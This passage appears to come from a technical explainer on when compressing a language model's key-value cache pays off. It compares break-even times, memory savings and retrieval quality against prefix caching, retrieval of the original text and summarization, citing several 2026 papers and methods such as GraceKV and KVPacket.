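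A document used only once is therefore a poor candidate for a Cartridge. Very fast compression can still be worthwhile within a single long answer, because each generated token attends to the cache. GraceKV, a method from *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place* (2026), takes about 2.35 seconds to compress a cache. If the smaller cache saved 5 milliseconds per generated token, it would make up that time after 470 tokens. The memory is freed as soon as compression ends.

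Compressing a short prompt saves little memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cache for a 26-token instruction takes up 3.4 MB, compared with 16 GB for the weights. Compressing the instruction to one gist token makes sense only for a service that keeps thousands of different instructions in memory.

Break-even calculations also assume that the answers stay equally good, which often isn't true when they depend on exact details. In those cases, retrieving passages of the original text is a strong alternative. In tests by Hardalov and colleagues, text retrieval scored 73.2 on TechQA, compared with 71.0 for retrieved Cartridges, and it also scored higher on FinQA. On LongHealth, retrieved Cartridges matched the accuracy of retrieved text (75.4%) while using 2,673 positions instead of 9,860.

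### What prefix caching changes

Many break-even claims compare compression with processing the whole text again for every query. Prefix caching already avoids that, with no loss of quality, by storing and reusing the full keys and values of a prompt's beginning. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* estimates that computing the cache for 128,000 tokens takes 25.0 seconds on an Nvidia B200, while fetching a stored copy takes 0.66 seconds. By the formula above, storing the cache saves time from the second query onward.

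Compression should then be compared with the 0.66 seconds it takes to fetch the full cache. Suppose compression takes a minute and shrinks the cache 26-fold, so that fetching takes 0.025 seconds. It saves more time than it takes after three queries if the alternative is recomputing the cache, but only after 95 if the alternative is fetching the full cache. If the full cache stays in the processor's memory, there is nothing to fetch, and compression can only free memory and speed up generation.

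Compression also saves less memory when users share a document. If 100 users ask about the same 10,000-token document, one stored copy can serve them all, so compression saves 1.26 GB in total. If they ask about 100 different documents, the caches take 131 GB, and 26-fold compression would reduce this to 5 GB. Compression is therefore most useful for a service with many long texts that users return to often.

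*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) adds a charge for storing the cache, which grows with time, and a transfer charge for every load. Both are proportional to the cache's size in bytes, so compression divides both by the compression ratio.

Prefix caching works only if everything from the start of the prompt matches exactly. Systems that retrieve documents often change their order or combination between requests, which breaks the match. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) cites one production service in which exact prefix caching could serve only 8% of requests. The paper tests ways to reuse documents cached separately, including KVPacket, which puts a few trained tokens around each document. These tokens make the cache slightly larger but let the model skip reprocessing the documents.

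Averaged over five models, KVPacket recovered 52% of the documents' benefit on questions that combine several documents. Reusing the caches with only their positions corrected recovered 21%. However, a method that recomputes just the first two tokens of each document recovered 46% and did about as well as KVPacket on the other two sets of questions. KVPacket also lost accuracy in 12 of 18 tests when the cache came from another version of the model, and retraining its tokens took about 20 processor-hours.

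Shi and colleagues note that the serving programs vLLM and SGLang include prefix caching and that commercial providers offer it. For conversations that outgrow the context window, Zweiger and colleagues report that deployed systems mostly summarize or drop older text. Summaries lose a great deal of information. In tests by Wagner and colleagues, they averaged 43.6% at a compression ratio of about 50, more than 20 points below KV-Surgeon. But they take seconds to write, people can read them, and any model can use them. Companies are also working on learned caches. *Still* comes from Baseten, which runs models for customers, and *Cartridges at Scale* comes from Amazon, but both papers report results from benchmarks rather than from customers' use.
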